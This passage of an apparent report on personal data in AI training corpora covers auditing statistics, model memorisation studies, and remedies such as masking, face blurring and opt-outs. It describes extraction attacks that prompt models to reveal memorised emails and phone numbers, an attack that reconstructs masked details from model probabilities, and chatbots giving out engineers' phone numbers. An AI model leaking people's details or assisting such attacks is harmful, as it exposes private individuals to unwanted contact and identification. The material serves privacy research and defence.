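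False alarms have the opposite effect. If the first detector also flagged 900 harmless items that the second did not, the formula would give 1,800 × 800 / 720, or 2,000. An auditor should therefore remove false alarms before comparing the lists.

The estimate is almost meaningless when the overlap between searches is small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) found 49 relevant markets with a keyword search and 56 with a search by meaning, and 30 were in both. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gives a total of about 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. If only 3 had been in both, that version would have given about 710, and another version, which Webster and Kemp prefer, would have given 2,640.

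The method can also be used to estimate how many images have faces that both of CommonPool's detectors missed. Both detectors found a face in about 17,600 of the 100,000 images. Rekognition alone found a real face in 854, and SCRFD alone flagged another 7,400, which nobody checked. If half of those 7,400 show a real face, the estimate is 854 × 3,700 / 17,600, or about 180 images missed by both. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that would add 23 million images to the total. The true number is probably higher, because small, dark faces are hard for both detectors.

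### When an auditor finds nothing

A dataset may contain cases even if a sample of it has none. If a share *p* of items are cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for *p*, a method called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

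If a check of 10,000 sampled items finds no cases, the upper limit on the rate in the full dataset is 0.03%. In a dataset the size of CommonPool, that would be 3.8 million items. If the person or software checking the sample catches only half the cases, the limit doubles.

Presidio flagged 2.4 million strings in C4 as social security numbers, and all 200 in a sample were false alarms. By the same rule, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, so as many as 36,000 of the flags could still be real.

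A full scan has no sampling error, but it can find only what it searches for. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) describes a search of all 1.8 million lines of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, for a list of email addresses and phone numbers from the energy company Enron. The search found none of them, but as the paper points out, the text could still contain other personal information.

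### Finds that give no rate

An auditor who finds a passport in a dataset can't estimate how common passports are in it without knowing how many items they searched and how they chose them. For the same reason, nobody can estimate the total number of children's photographs in LAION-5B from those that Human Rights Watch found.

Hong and colleagues also used keywords to find résumés, but they searched a random sample, so they could scale up their count to estimate a total. That total is still a lower bound, and its confidence interval does not account for the résumés that their searches and checks missed.

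Auditors also cannot estimate a rate by reading only the items with the highest scores or the most popular websites. For this reason, *You Get What You Sample* (2026), which tests ways of sampling websites for security flaws, excludes a "top N" selection from its comparison of estimates.

### Duplicates and dead links

*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) found that about 700 million of the dataset's two billion images were duplicates. A random sample can still give the right number of items, but the number of people may be much smaller.

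A sample will rarely reveal duplicates. If a résumé appears twice in a dataset and an auditor draws one item in a thousand, a sample with one copy has only a one in a thousand chance of including the other. The auditor has to search the full dataset for copies of each résumé found. To estimate the number of distinct résumés, one that appears four times should count as a quarter before scaling up. In text datasets, one phone directory can contain thousands of numbers, so it is safer to estimate the number of affected documents than the number of identifiers.

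Dead links make it unclear which dataset a total describes. The 168 résumés came from images that still downloaded in April 2025, when 21.4% of links failed. If the missing images had contained résumés at the same rate, the dataset would have had about 214,000 résumés when it was released. That is probably too high, because links with résumé-related captions were less likely to be broken. The assumption is safer for faces, because SCRFD had marked an average of 0.587 faces per image in images that no longer download, compared with 0.558 in the others. A developer can avoid the problem by sampling the downloaded files that will go into training.

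### Choosing a sample size before training

To estimate a total to within 20% either way with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 96 affected items in the sample, because (1.96 / 0.2)² is about 96. Dividing 96 by the expected share of affected items gives the sample size. A small pilot sample can give a first estimate of that share.

| Share affected | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one case | Sample for an estimate within 20% |
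|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 96 million |

At 30 seconds per document, reading 96,000 documents would take 800 hours.

Lawyers who search company files for evidence often use much smaller samples. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of two percentage points. That margin is too wide for rare identifiers. In the example of a million documents, the detector leaves 980,600 unflagged, and 500 of these contain an identifier. Two percentage points of the unflagged documents is about 19,600, far more than the 500 being estimated, and a sample of 2,399 would contain about one of the 500.

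Sampling suspicious items more heavily saves a lot of reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) uses a model's scores to do this for harmful posts on a platform, and corrects for the uneven sampling so that the estimate remains unbiased.

Suppose a detector gives high scores to 10,000 of a million documents. The developer reads 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 990,000, and finds 300 cases in the first group and two in the second. Each case found in the first group represents 10 cases and each in the second represents 990, so the estimated total is 3,000 + 1,980, or 4,980. The two cases account for 40% of the total and nearly all the uncertainty, since a count of two is consistent with about 240 to 7,200 cases in that group. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that errors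 are particularly serious in large groups where cases are rare. The developer should therefore spend most of any extra reading time on documents the detector did not flag.

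## What harm can follow if personal information stays in the training data?

A model may reproduce personal information from its training data for someone who has never seen the dataset, and anyone with a copy of the dataset can search it directly. Researchers have mostly measured what models reproduce, although searching a dataset for personal information often takes less skill than extracting it from a model.

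### What models repeat

Suppose a model's training data includes the note about Ines Okonjo, which ends "Email ines.okonjo@example.org or call 214-555-0142." A tester gives the model everything up to the word "call" and has it continue with the most likely token at each step. If the model produces 214-555-0142, testers usually conclude that it has memorised the number.

Subramani and colleagues used the 483 identifiers they had confirmed by hand to run this test on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Each prompt contained up to 80 tokens of the text before the identifier. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly. The phone column in the table combines numbers with and without a country code.

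| Model size (parameters) | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 4.2% |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, but the two largest reproduced equally many. Phone numbers show no clear trend, and the 4.2% represents only six phone numbers. If the rate for emails held across the estimated 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile, the largest model could reproduce about 2.5 million of them, though many would be duplicates.

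This test assumes that the attacker has the text before the identifier, as someone with a redacted copy of the document would. Longer prompts extract more identifiers. According to *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), the model GPT Neo 1.3B leaked 96 email addresses with 50-token prompts and almost twice as many with 200-token prompts.

An attacker may not need any of the original text to extract personal information from a model. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven models trained on the Pile, which includes a large collection of emails from Enron. The largest model was GPT-J. Given 5,000 prompts with no text from any real email, it produced an average of 374 real Enron addresses, compared with 413 when the prompts contained the opening words of real emails. The original text helped more with phone numbers, raising the average from 76 to 180.

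*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts how Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 in 2021 just by sending it prompts. It also describes later work in which a filter blocked every exact repeat of the training text, but the model still output memorised information in slightly altered form. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that image generators could produce near-copies of training pictures. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted personal information from ChatGPT.

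### Repetition and dilution

Models reproduce only a small part of their training data, and how often a piece of text is repeated there strongly affects whether they reproduce it. Makhlouf and colleagues pooled the results of all their tests and grouped the Enron email addresses by how often they appear in the training data.

| Times in the training data | Addresses recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
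| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–13 | 314 of 67,229 | 0.5% |
| 14–49 | 335 of 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.9% |

One fifth of the addresses appeared at least 14 times, and these made up 83% of the addresses recovered. Removing duplicate documents therefore lowers the risk, but it would miss many of these repeats because an address in an email signature appears in many different messages. To find them, a developer would have to count how often each address appears.

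Addresses that appear often may also be easier to guess than rare ones. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by planting invented biographies in training data and choosing at random how many times each appeared, from 0 to 256. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For biographies that appeared 16 times, a tester who already knew most of the details could get the model to supply a missing one almost every time, but a tester who knew only the name did much worse.

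A model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the biographies less well than a model of the same size trained on fewer tokens, although each biography appeared the same number of times. Smaller models forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend using larger corpora and putting sensitive data early in training. But web text added to dilute one person's details will usually contain other people's details.

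The models also memorised personal details, and could supply them, when the training data contained differently worded versions of a biography. A developer who removes only exact duplicates will leave these versions in.

### Memory or guesswork

A model can also produce a real email address by guessing it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such guesses explain most of the leaks other researchers have reported. They tested mGPT, an older family of multilingual models, on identifiers from its training data in 32 languages. When given the text that came before each identifier, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

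Luo and colleagues then measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. Suppose a web page lists the fax number 214-555-0143 just before the phone number 214-555-0142. The first nine of their ten digits match, so the overlap is 0.9. For phone numbers that the largest model got right, the average overlap was 0.85, compared with 0.18 for the others. When they counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the model recovered almost none.

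Researchers also asked the model for people's email addresses without giving it the original text. Most of the addresses it got right closely matched the person's name, and about 80% were at public providers, mainly Gmail.

This method can overcorrect and miss information the model has memorised. If a model has memorised maren.tveit@gmail.com, the overlap rule will exclude that address whenever "Maren Tveit" is in the prompt. A better check is to run the same test on similar material that the model has never seen.

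*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a model's apparent memorisation of Wikipedia text could be guesswork. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages from articles that appeared after that data ended. Guesswork could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

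Email addresses and phone numbers are short, so the 13.6% for Pythia probably includes some guesses. Subramani and colleagues did not test the model on identifiers that were not in its training data, which would have shown how many were guesses.

Guesswork is a weaker explanation for the Enron phone numbers. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1.4% of the numbers that appeared once and 26.3% of those that appeared at least 46 times. A model will sometimes guess a real number, because numbers at one company often share their first six digits, but guessing alone would not produce such a large difference.

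When a model gives someone's number to a stranger, the harm to that person is the same whether the model memorized the number or guessed it. The difference matters to a developer, because deleting Maren Tveit's address from the training data will not stop a model from guessing it from her name.

A model may also have memorised something that it will almost never produce. By the rule of three, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting something that the model produces one time in a thousand. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word with 100,000 attempts per passage. Models presumably also memorise more personal information than an attacker could expect to extract, though an attacker who wants one phone number needs to extract it only once.

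Some attackers only want to know whether a person is in the training data. If the dataset consisted of one clinic's patients, this would reveal that the person was a patient there. Luo and colleagues tried eight ways of detecting whether texts with email addresses were in the training data, and none did much better than chance. Wei and colleagues had more success with texts that appeared many times.

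### Chatbots that give out phone numbers

Most of these tests use older open models, because the tester needs to know what is in the training data. It is hard to tell what the results mean for current commercial chatbots. Those models are much larger, which tends to increase memorisation, but their training corpora are also much larger, so each identifier makes up a smaller share of the data. Companies also train chatbots to refuse some requests for personal information. The evidence about current chatbots comes mostly from individual cases.

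A chatbot can give out a person's phone number, leading strangers to contact them. Gizmodo (2026) recounts a case from a 2026 MIT Technology Review article by Eileen Guo, in which a software developer in Israel began getting customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a similar case in Spain, where an engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses.

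A chatbot that gives out a phone number might have learned it from training data, found it through a web search or made it up. Gizmodo notes that people assume such numbers come from training data. Models make up contact details very often, and an invented phone number can still belong to someone. In one of the Enron tests, GPT-Neo 1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, and only 27 matched addresses in the Enron emails.

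In the Spanish case, two companies' chatbots are unlikely to have invented the same number independently. They may have found it on the same web page or learned it from the same training text, or the engineer's number may resemble one that people use as an example. If the chatbots found the number through a web search, removing it from the training data would not have stopped the calls.

### Recognising the people in the training data

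A face recognition model may become better at recognising the people in its training pictures, even though it does not output the pictures themselves. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, tested this with ArcFace, then one of the best open models. Its training data had 5.2 million images of 93,431 people, taken from MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset of celebrities.

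The experiment used 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not, with 50 photographs of each. Each trial placed one photograph of a person among a million pictures of other people and searched for it with a different photograph of the same person. The table shows how often the search ranked the right photograph first.

| Group | In the training data | Not in the training data |
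|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Women | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Men | 78.5% | 77.3% |

Most of the difference came from women. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with training, because Dulhanty and Wong did not randomly choose who was in the training data. Those people may have been more famous, with clearer photographs online. Both groups came from a second celebrity dataset, so some of the test photographs may also have been in the training data.

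Even if the whole difference is real, the model still found about three quarters of the people it had not trained on. Keeping someone's face out of the training data therefore gives them little protection from face recognition. It matters much more whether their photograph is in the collection that the police or a company searches.

### Harm from the dataset itself

A dataset puts pictures and details from millions of websites in one file, which makes people easier to find. CommonPool includes boxes that mark where faces appear in its images, so anyone collecting faces doesn't have to detect them. LAION's search tool let anyone look up other people with a written description. The tool's website has closed, but Hong and colleagues note that people can still get the code and run it themselves.

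People can be identified from a dataset even if it leaves out their names. MegaFace, a face recognition dataset released in 2016, contained 4.7 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, many of them showing people who were not celebrities. According to Dulhanty and Wong, the New York Times showed in 2019 that account details attached to the pictures made it easy to identify people.

Copies of a dataset can also keep circulating after its publisher withdraws it. Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M off its website in June 2019, after the MegaPixels project documented where the pictures came from. People could still get the data through file-sharing networks and in datasets derived from it. A group at Imperial College London distributed a cleaned version for a competition that year. Dulhanty and Wong used that version in their study, although they were concerned that nobody in the dataset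 had given consent. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but the research arms of many companies cited the dataset in their publications.

Parents uploaded pictures of their children to Flickr, and researchers used them to develop face recognition, according to the New York Times investigation of MegaFace, "How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology".

Some people use AI to make sexual images from children's photographs. Human Rights Watch's report on Australian children mentions about 50 girls in Melbourne who said in 2024 that someone had done this with their social media photographs. Whoever did it needed the girls' photographs and a suitable model, but the model did not have to be trained on pictures of those girls. Training data still contributes, because a model that has learned from pictures of children and from pornography can combine the two. Removing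 one child's photograph from a dataset would therefore not protect that child from this abuse.

Removing personal information gives more protection against someone who searches the dataset for a particular child. An entry for a newborn in Brazil, for example, gave the baby's name and the hospital's exact location. There seems to be no published case of a stranger using a dataset this way.

### Information that was already public

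Much of the personal information in these datasets is still on the web. If a search engine can find someone's phone number in seconds, a model that occasionally repeats it adds little risk. Deleting the number from a dataset also doesn't remove it from the web page. Phone companies made the same kind of information public for much of the twentieth century by delivering a book of most households' names, addresses and numbers to everyone in town.

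The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that making information public in one setting does not make every later use acceptable. In her theory of contextual integrity, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a new use violates privacy if it breaks those norms. To judge a use, she asks who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

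The student whose name and photograph appeared in a news article about a queer event gave them to the news outlet for its readers, as part of a story. CommonPool makes them available to anyone who downloads the dataset, on terms unrelated to that story. The student may reasonably object to this even though the article is still online. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work on language models, which similarly argues that people still expect privacy when developers train on their public information.

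The effort needed to find personal information can also protect privacy, and a dataset can remove that protection. In 1989, the US Supreme Court considered whether the FBI had to release a man's criminal record to journalists. Much of the information was already public in courthouses and police stations, but the court held that compiling it in one place changed the privacy interest. It described the scattered records as having "practical obscurity". Similarly, few people could have found the unlisted YouTube video before a still from it ended up in LAION-5B.

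These arguments lead to different decisions about what to remove. A developer concerned with obscurity can ask whether a stranger could still find the information with an ordinary search, and so would keep a shop's phone number but remove a CV that its owner has deleted. A developer concerned with contextual integrity may need to remove even information that is easy to find, because the people who shared it did so for another purpose.

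Contextual integrity is harder to apply, partly because people disagree about the norms for training AI. For example, a politician's press office may be glad for a model to learn her views, while a blogger with the same number of readers may not want this. The developer also needs to know where the information came from, and this is often unclear for CommonPool's images.

A photo's licence does not show that the person in it agreed to its reuse, because the photographer usually grants the licence and may never have asked them. The Flickr pictures in MegaFace had Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said in 2019 that copyright is not a good tool for protecting privacy.

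## What can be done with flagged material, and does it protect people?

A developer who finds personal information in a corpus has to choose how much of the surrounding material to remove with it. Suppose a falconry club's website has a photograph of Ines Okonjo with a hawk on her glove, captioned "Ines Okonjo flies Juno at Dallas airport, 12 May 2024. Bookings 214-555-0142." The table shows what each choice would do to this item.

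| Choice | What stays in the training data | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the club's website | Nothing from the site | Every page about hawks, including those that mention nobody |
| Drop the item | The rest of the site | A clear picture of a hawk on a glove |
| Mask the caption | "[NAME] flies Juno at Dallas airport, [DATE]. Bookings [PHONE]", and her face | Little, but a model may learn to write placeholders |
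| Replace the identifiers | "Carla Jensen flies Juno at Dallas airport, 3 June 2024. Bookings 214-555-0187", and her face | The truth of the caption |
| Blur her face | The full caption and the rest of the picture | Anything close to the face, such as sunglasses |
| Honour opt-outs | Everything, unless she or the club has objected | Whatever the objectors' pages contained |

If a developer masks the caption and blurs the face, the airport and the hawk remain, and they may be enough to find her. Dropping the item removes those clues, but only from this copy. If a local newspaper ran the same picture, the corpus still contains it under another URL.

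### Masking and replacing text

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured what masking removes and its drawbacks. They extended real medical and legal questions from Reddit into chatbot conversations, adding invented names, birth dates and addresses. They then used Presidio to replace the identifiers it found with placeholders. The table gives the results for the medical conversations, counting an identifier as masked even if Presidio labeled it as the wrong type. The legal results are almost identical.

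| Type | Real identifiers that Presidio masked | Masks that covered a real identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person's name | 100% | 69% |
| Web address | 100% | 63% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date | 100% | 13% |

More than a third of the locations stayed in the text. Presidio masked every real date, but for each one it also masked about seven other things, including postcodes and quantities of medication. This leaves fewer doses for a medical model to learn from, and the developer may not notice because a page full of placeholders looks well protected.

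Models trained on the masked conversations scored only slightly worse on general measures of text quality, but much worse on tasks that need personal details, such as drafting an email to the user's doctor. About 36% of their medical replies and 15% of their legal replies contained a placeholder instead of the name or date the user had supplied, compared with none of the replies from models trained on the unmasked text.

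Realistic substitutes avoid the problem, but making them takes a lot of care. For their dataset, Furukawa and Oprea chose names to suit each person's stated gender and ethnicity, birth dates to fit the age, and postcodes to fit the city, and gave the same person the same details in every conversation. This is harder with a web corpus, because the software first has to work out which mentions refer to the same person. If the detector misses a real name, substitutes protect it better than placeholders would, because a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones.

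The main drawback is that substitutes make true text false. If software replaces the name in "Marie Curie discovered radium" with another, the model learns an error, whereas a placeholder only leaves a gap. An invented phone number may also belong to a real person, unless the developer takes it from a range reserved for fiction, as in the table above.

### Blurring faces

Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) blurred the faces in ImageNet for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*. To find the faces, they ran Amazon's Rekognition on 1,431,093 images and paid people to correct the boxes it drew around them. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. The free software that Prabhu and Birhane used had found faces in about 6% of a slightly smaller set of the images, so a developer who blurred only those would have left most of the people visible.

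Yang and colleagues then trained 15 kinds of image classifier on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces, and on pictures with a plain grey box over each face. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Measure | Original | Blurred | Grey box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess correct | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Correct answer in the top five guesses | 89.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

Blurring faces reduced accuracy much more for objects that people hold or wear near the face. Top-five accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. First-guess accuracy also fell by 13 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 17 for Siberian huskies, although most of those pictures contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that the models were choosing almost arbitrarily between them, and the top-five scores hardly moved. First-guess accuracy in a single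 category is therefore a poor measure of the effect of blurring.

Covering faces with a grey box lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points more than blurring them, and the box removes everything it covers. Since networks can learn to recognise blurred faces, the box seems the better choice for most classifiers.

Blurring faces also made models slightly worse in *DataComp*, where CommonPool's curators trained models on two filtered versions of the data, each with and without blurring. The average score across their tests fell from 24.6% to 24.3% for one version and from 30.1% to 29.8% for the other. The curators warn that blurring may do more harm to models that generate pictures, especially of faces, presumably because those models would learn to draw blurred faces.

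Hong and colleagues point out that the models trained on blurred pictures could still classify people by race and gender much better than chance. The curators suggested that the models were using clues outside the face, or that the blurring had missed some faces. Both are likely, because hair, hands and clothes stay visible, and the curators shrank each image to 224 pixels before looking for faces, which makes small faces easy to miss. Running the detector on larger images would find more faces to blur, but hair, hands and clothes would still be visible.

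### Datasets without people

Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (*PASS*, 2021) tried to build an image dataset with no people in it. They started with 100 million Flickr pictures and kept the 17 million whose licence allows reuse with credit. Discarding broken and single-colour files left 10 million. They then used a face detector and a person detector to remove pictures of people, which left 6 million. From these they sampled about 1.5 million, with at most 80 from any photographer.

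Paid annotators then spent three weeks checking the sample for people, body parts, names, number plates and signatures, as well as offensive content. They flagged about 2%, or some 30,000 pictures. Not all of these showed people, but a developer who relied on the two detectors alone would have been wrong to call the dataset free of personal information.

The final dataset has about 1.4 million pictures. Asano and colleagues used it to train models that learn from unlabeled pictures, then tested those models on other tasks. They compared the dataset with ImageNet and with a version of ImageNet from which software had removed the people. The scores are accuracy, except in the last row, which gives average precision.

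| Task | ImageNet | ImageNet without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising kinds of place | 50.1% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Recognising plant specimens | 42.3% | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| Recognising common objects and animals | 91.6% | 90.7% | 81.0% |
| Detecting people | 55.5% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

The large drop in the third row probably has little to do with people, because ImageNet contains every category in that test. The last row is less surprising than it looks because the models had further training on pictures of people before the test, so PASS replaced only the first stage of training. Asano and colleagues say that PASS cannot be used to learn models of people.

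The paper concludes that excluding people from this first stage has almost no effect, which holds for the models that learned without labels. But for a model trained on ImageNet's labels, removing the people lowered accuracy at recognising places from 51.5% to 40.0%. A developer who uses labels should test the effect before assuming it is small.

Excluding people from the training data suits a model that sorts pictures of plants or machine parts. It doesn't suit a chatbot, because a language model trained on text that mentions nobody could answer few questions about history.

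### Opt-outs

An opt-out puts the burden on people who often don't know that they are in a dataset. Hong and colleagues argue that search-and-remove tools therefore don't give meaningful consent. A robots.txt file is also controlled by the site's owner, so people whose information is on someone else's site, like Okonjo on the falconry club's, can't edit it to opt out.

A crawl from 2016 reflects site owners' preferences at the time, which may have changed since. CommonPool's download tool respects tags that mark individual images as off-limits to crawlers, but one of its developers told the auditors that, for practical reasons, it does not check a site's current robots.txt.

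*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Apertus, the Swiss open language model, removed text from websites that blocked AI crawlers. They took the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text, and checked each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If it blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the site's text from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

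That is a modest drawback for applying objections to twelve years of crawls, but the method favours large sites. A small club's website or a personal blog may fall outside the top million, and then nobody reads its file. The developers also kept the text of sites whose file they could not fetch. Some of those sites had gone offline, and people who deleted their blogs may have wanted the contents removed.

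### What developers remove

In the text that remained, the Apertus developers masked the few types of identifier they searched for, except in code and mathematical text, where patterns produce too many false alarms. The masking in FineWeb2 and Dolma is similarly limited, so names mostly stay in these corpora, along with medical details and descriptions like the falconer's.

Apertus has a second safeguard during training. Its developers left about 2% of the tokens out of the training objective, so the model never learns to predict them and tends to diverge from the original text at those points. They tested this by inserting passages from old books into the data up to 128 times, and report that it prevents word-for-word recall. It probably protects short identifiers less. If a phone number is six tokens long and the developers skip one token in fifty, nearly nine in ten such numbers contain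 no skipped token.

The leading companies reveal much less. In the model card for Privacy Filter, de Bourcy and colleagues write that OpenAI wants models "to learn about the world, not about private individuals". This aim doesn't show which of OpenAI's models, if any, were trained on data the tool had cleaned, or at what threshold. They also warn that the tool does not guarantee anonymity. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) cites reports on Google's Gemma models as an example of filtering personal information, and reports on Google's Gemini as examples of testing whether a model has memorised it.

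Outsiders can check hardly any of this, because most of the leading companies give no third party direct access to their training data. Anyone can prompt the finished model, but a refusal to give out a phone number doesn't show whether the company deleted the number from the data, trained the model to refuse, or filtered its output. Furukawa and Oprea note that an output filter leaves the memorised information in the model. A company could settle the question by letting an auditor run a detector on a random sample of its cleaned corpus and publish the counts.

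### How removing one person's details can expose another's

Deleting some people's details from training data can change whose details a model repeats. Borkar and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each once, and trained GPT-2 XL further on the result. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and noted every address from the training data that it produced. They then deleted those addresses and retrained from the same starting point. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses from the training data only after four rounds of deletion.

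The same thing happened when they deleted a random tenth of the addresses. Because training is partly random, they also trained five more models with nothing deleted, and these exposed fewer new addresses. Some addresses were probably already close to being exposed, since they were about as predictable to the first model as the ones it did produce.

Deleting addresses can still help, because another of their experiments shows that people whose addresses stay in the data are usually safer when it contains fewer other addresses. They trained ten models on growing numbers of addresses. The model trained on all of them produced 283, compared with 57 for the model trained on half. It also produced over seven times as many addresses from the smallest set as the model trained on that set alone. The deletion experiments are compatible with this, because they show that new addresses appear, but not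 that the total rises.

Removing every email address before training gives the most protection. A developer who deletes addresses only when their owners ask should test whether the retrained model newly exposes other people's addresses, since those people have no way of knowing if it does.

Later training can also cause a model to produce an email address that it saw earlier but did not produce at the time. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed the later text containing the names in those addresses and trained again, all but 10 stopped appearing. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' messages should therefore also test for personal details from the earlier training data. The experiments cover only email addresses and fairly small models, so how large these effects are in current commercial models is unknown.

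### Working out what the masks hide

A masked copy of a dataset offers less protection if the developer trained a model on the original. Furukawa and Oprea simulated an attacker who has a person's name and masked medical conversation and uses the model to guess the masked details. The attacker collects the model's most likely answers and ranks each one by how much the information about this person raises its probability. Ranking by probability alone would put common cities first for everyone.

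With 50 guesses, the attacker had the right city 22.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the same model before it was trained on the conversations. With five guesses, the figures were 3.3% and 0.9%. Birth dates were much harder to guess, and the attacker had the right one 2.6% of the time with 50 guesses. An attacker who had only the name still found the right email address within 50 guesses 15.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% before training.

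Allowing 50 guesses is generous when the target is a city, but an attacker can easily try 50 email addresses. The attacker also needs to see the probabilities behind the model's answers. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which was enough for a simplified attack to raise the rate for email addresses from 5.5% to 13.2%.

Furukawa and Oprea do not report how well the attack works on models trained on the masked conversations. Presidio masked every email address, so an attacker should do no better than guessing at those. Cities would probably still leak, because many locations stayed in the text.

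Someone can also identify a person from masked material without using the model. Asano and colleagues note that a reverse image search can find the original of a picture with a blurred face. Similarly, searching for the words around a placeholder in masked web text may lead to the page with the name on it. CommonPool's users don't need to search, because the table contains each picture's address and they can turn the blurring off.

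Even if the original page has gone, the remaining details may be enough to identify someone. Furukawa and Oprea cite work by Lermen and colleagues in which language models searched large collections of text for clues to people's identities in order to name them. This puts people like the teacher with twins who moved from Norway at risk. A colleague could already recognise her post, but a program can go through millions of posts and compare each with public profiles.

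Before training, a developer can measure the risk that people are still identifiable in masked material. They could give a capable language model with web access a few hundred masked items, ask it to name the people, and check its answers against the originals. This test would cover people who can be identified from details that aren't on any list of identifier types. The developer would have to run it under the same security as the audit, because every correct answer identifies someone.

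### What filters remove by mistake

Deleting too much also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter sometimes masks public figures and organisations when the context is unclear. A model trained on the masked text may learn less about a town's mayor than about a head of state, whose name is easier to recognise as public. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, models trained on masked text often replaced the names of hospitals and law firms with a placeholder for a person or a date, which makes an answer about nearby clinics useless.

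Filters can also remove data about some groups more than others. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out*, studied a filter that keeps an image only if CLIP judges that the caption fits it. The filter was more likely to discard items about LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already rare in the data. They also cite an earlier audit of C4, which found that its list of banned words was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalised groups.

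A privacy filter could easily remove a disproportionate amount of text about minorities. Suppose a developer deletes every item that gives a person's name alongside their sexual orientation or religion. People tend to mention these when they differ from what a reader would assume, so most of the deleted items would be about minorities. Masking the names instead would protect most of the people in those items and keep the rest of the text for training.

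If a face detector finds light-skinned faces more reliably than dark-skinned ones, blurring the faces it finds gives dark-skinned people less protection, while dropping those images removes light-skinned people from the data at a higher rate. CommonPool's curators tested their detector on FairFace, a set of faces labelled by group, and it found the central face in every picture. That result is reassuring for large, clear faces but is little evidence of how well the detector finds small ones in the background.

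Even when the detector finds every face, obscuring them may not protect everyone equally. *Fairly Private* (2023) reports that protection varied with race and gender, and the gap was smaller with pixelation than with blurring. The test deliberately used a dataset with groups of unequal size, so it can't show whether the gap comes from the method or the data.

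## What does European law require of someone who trains on personal data?

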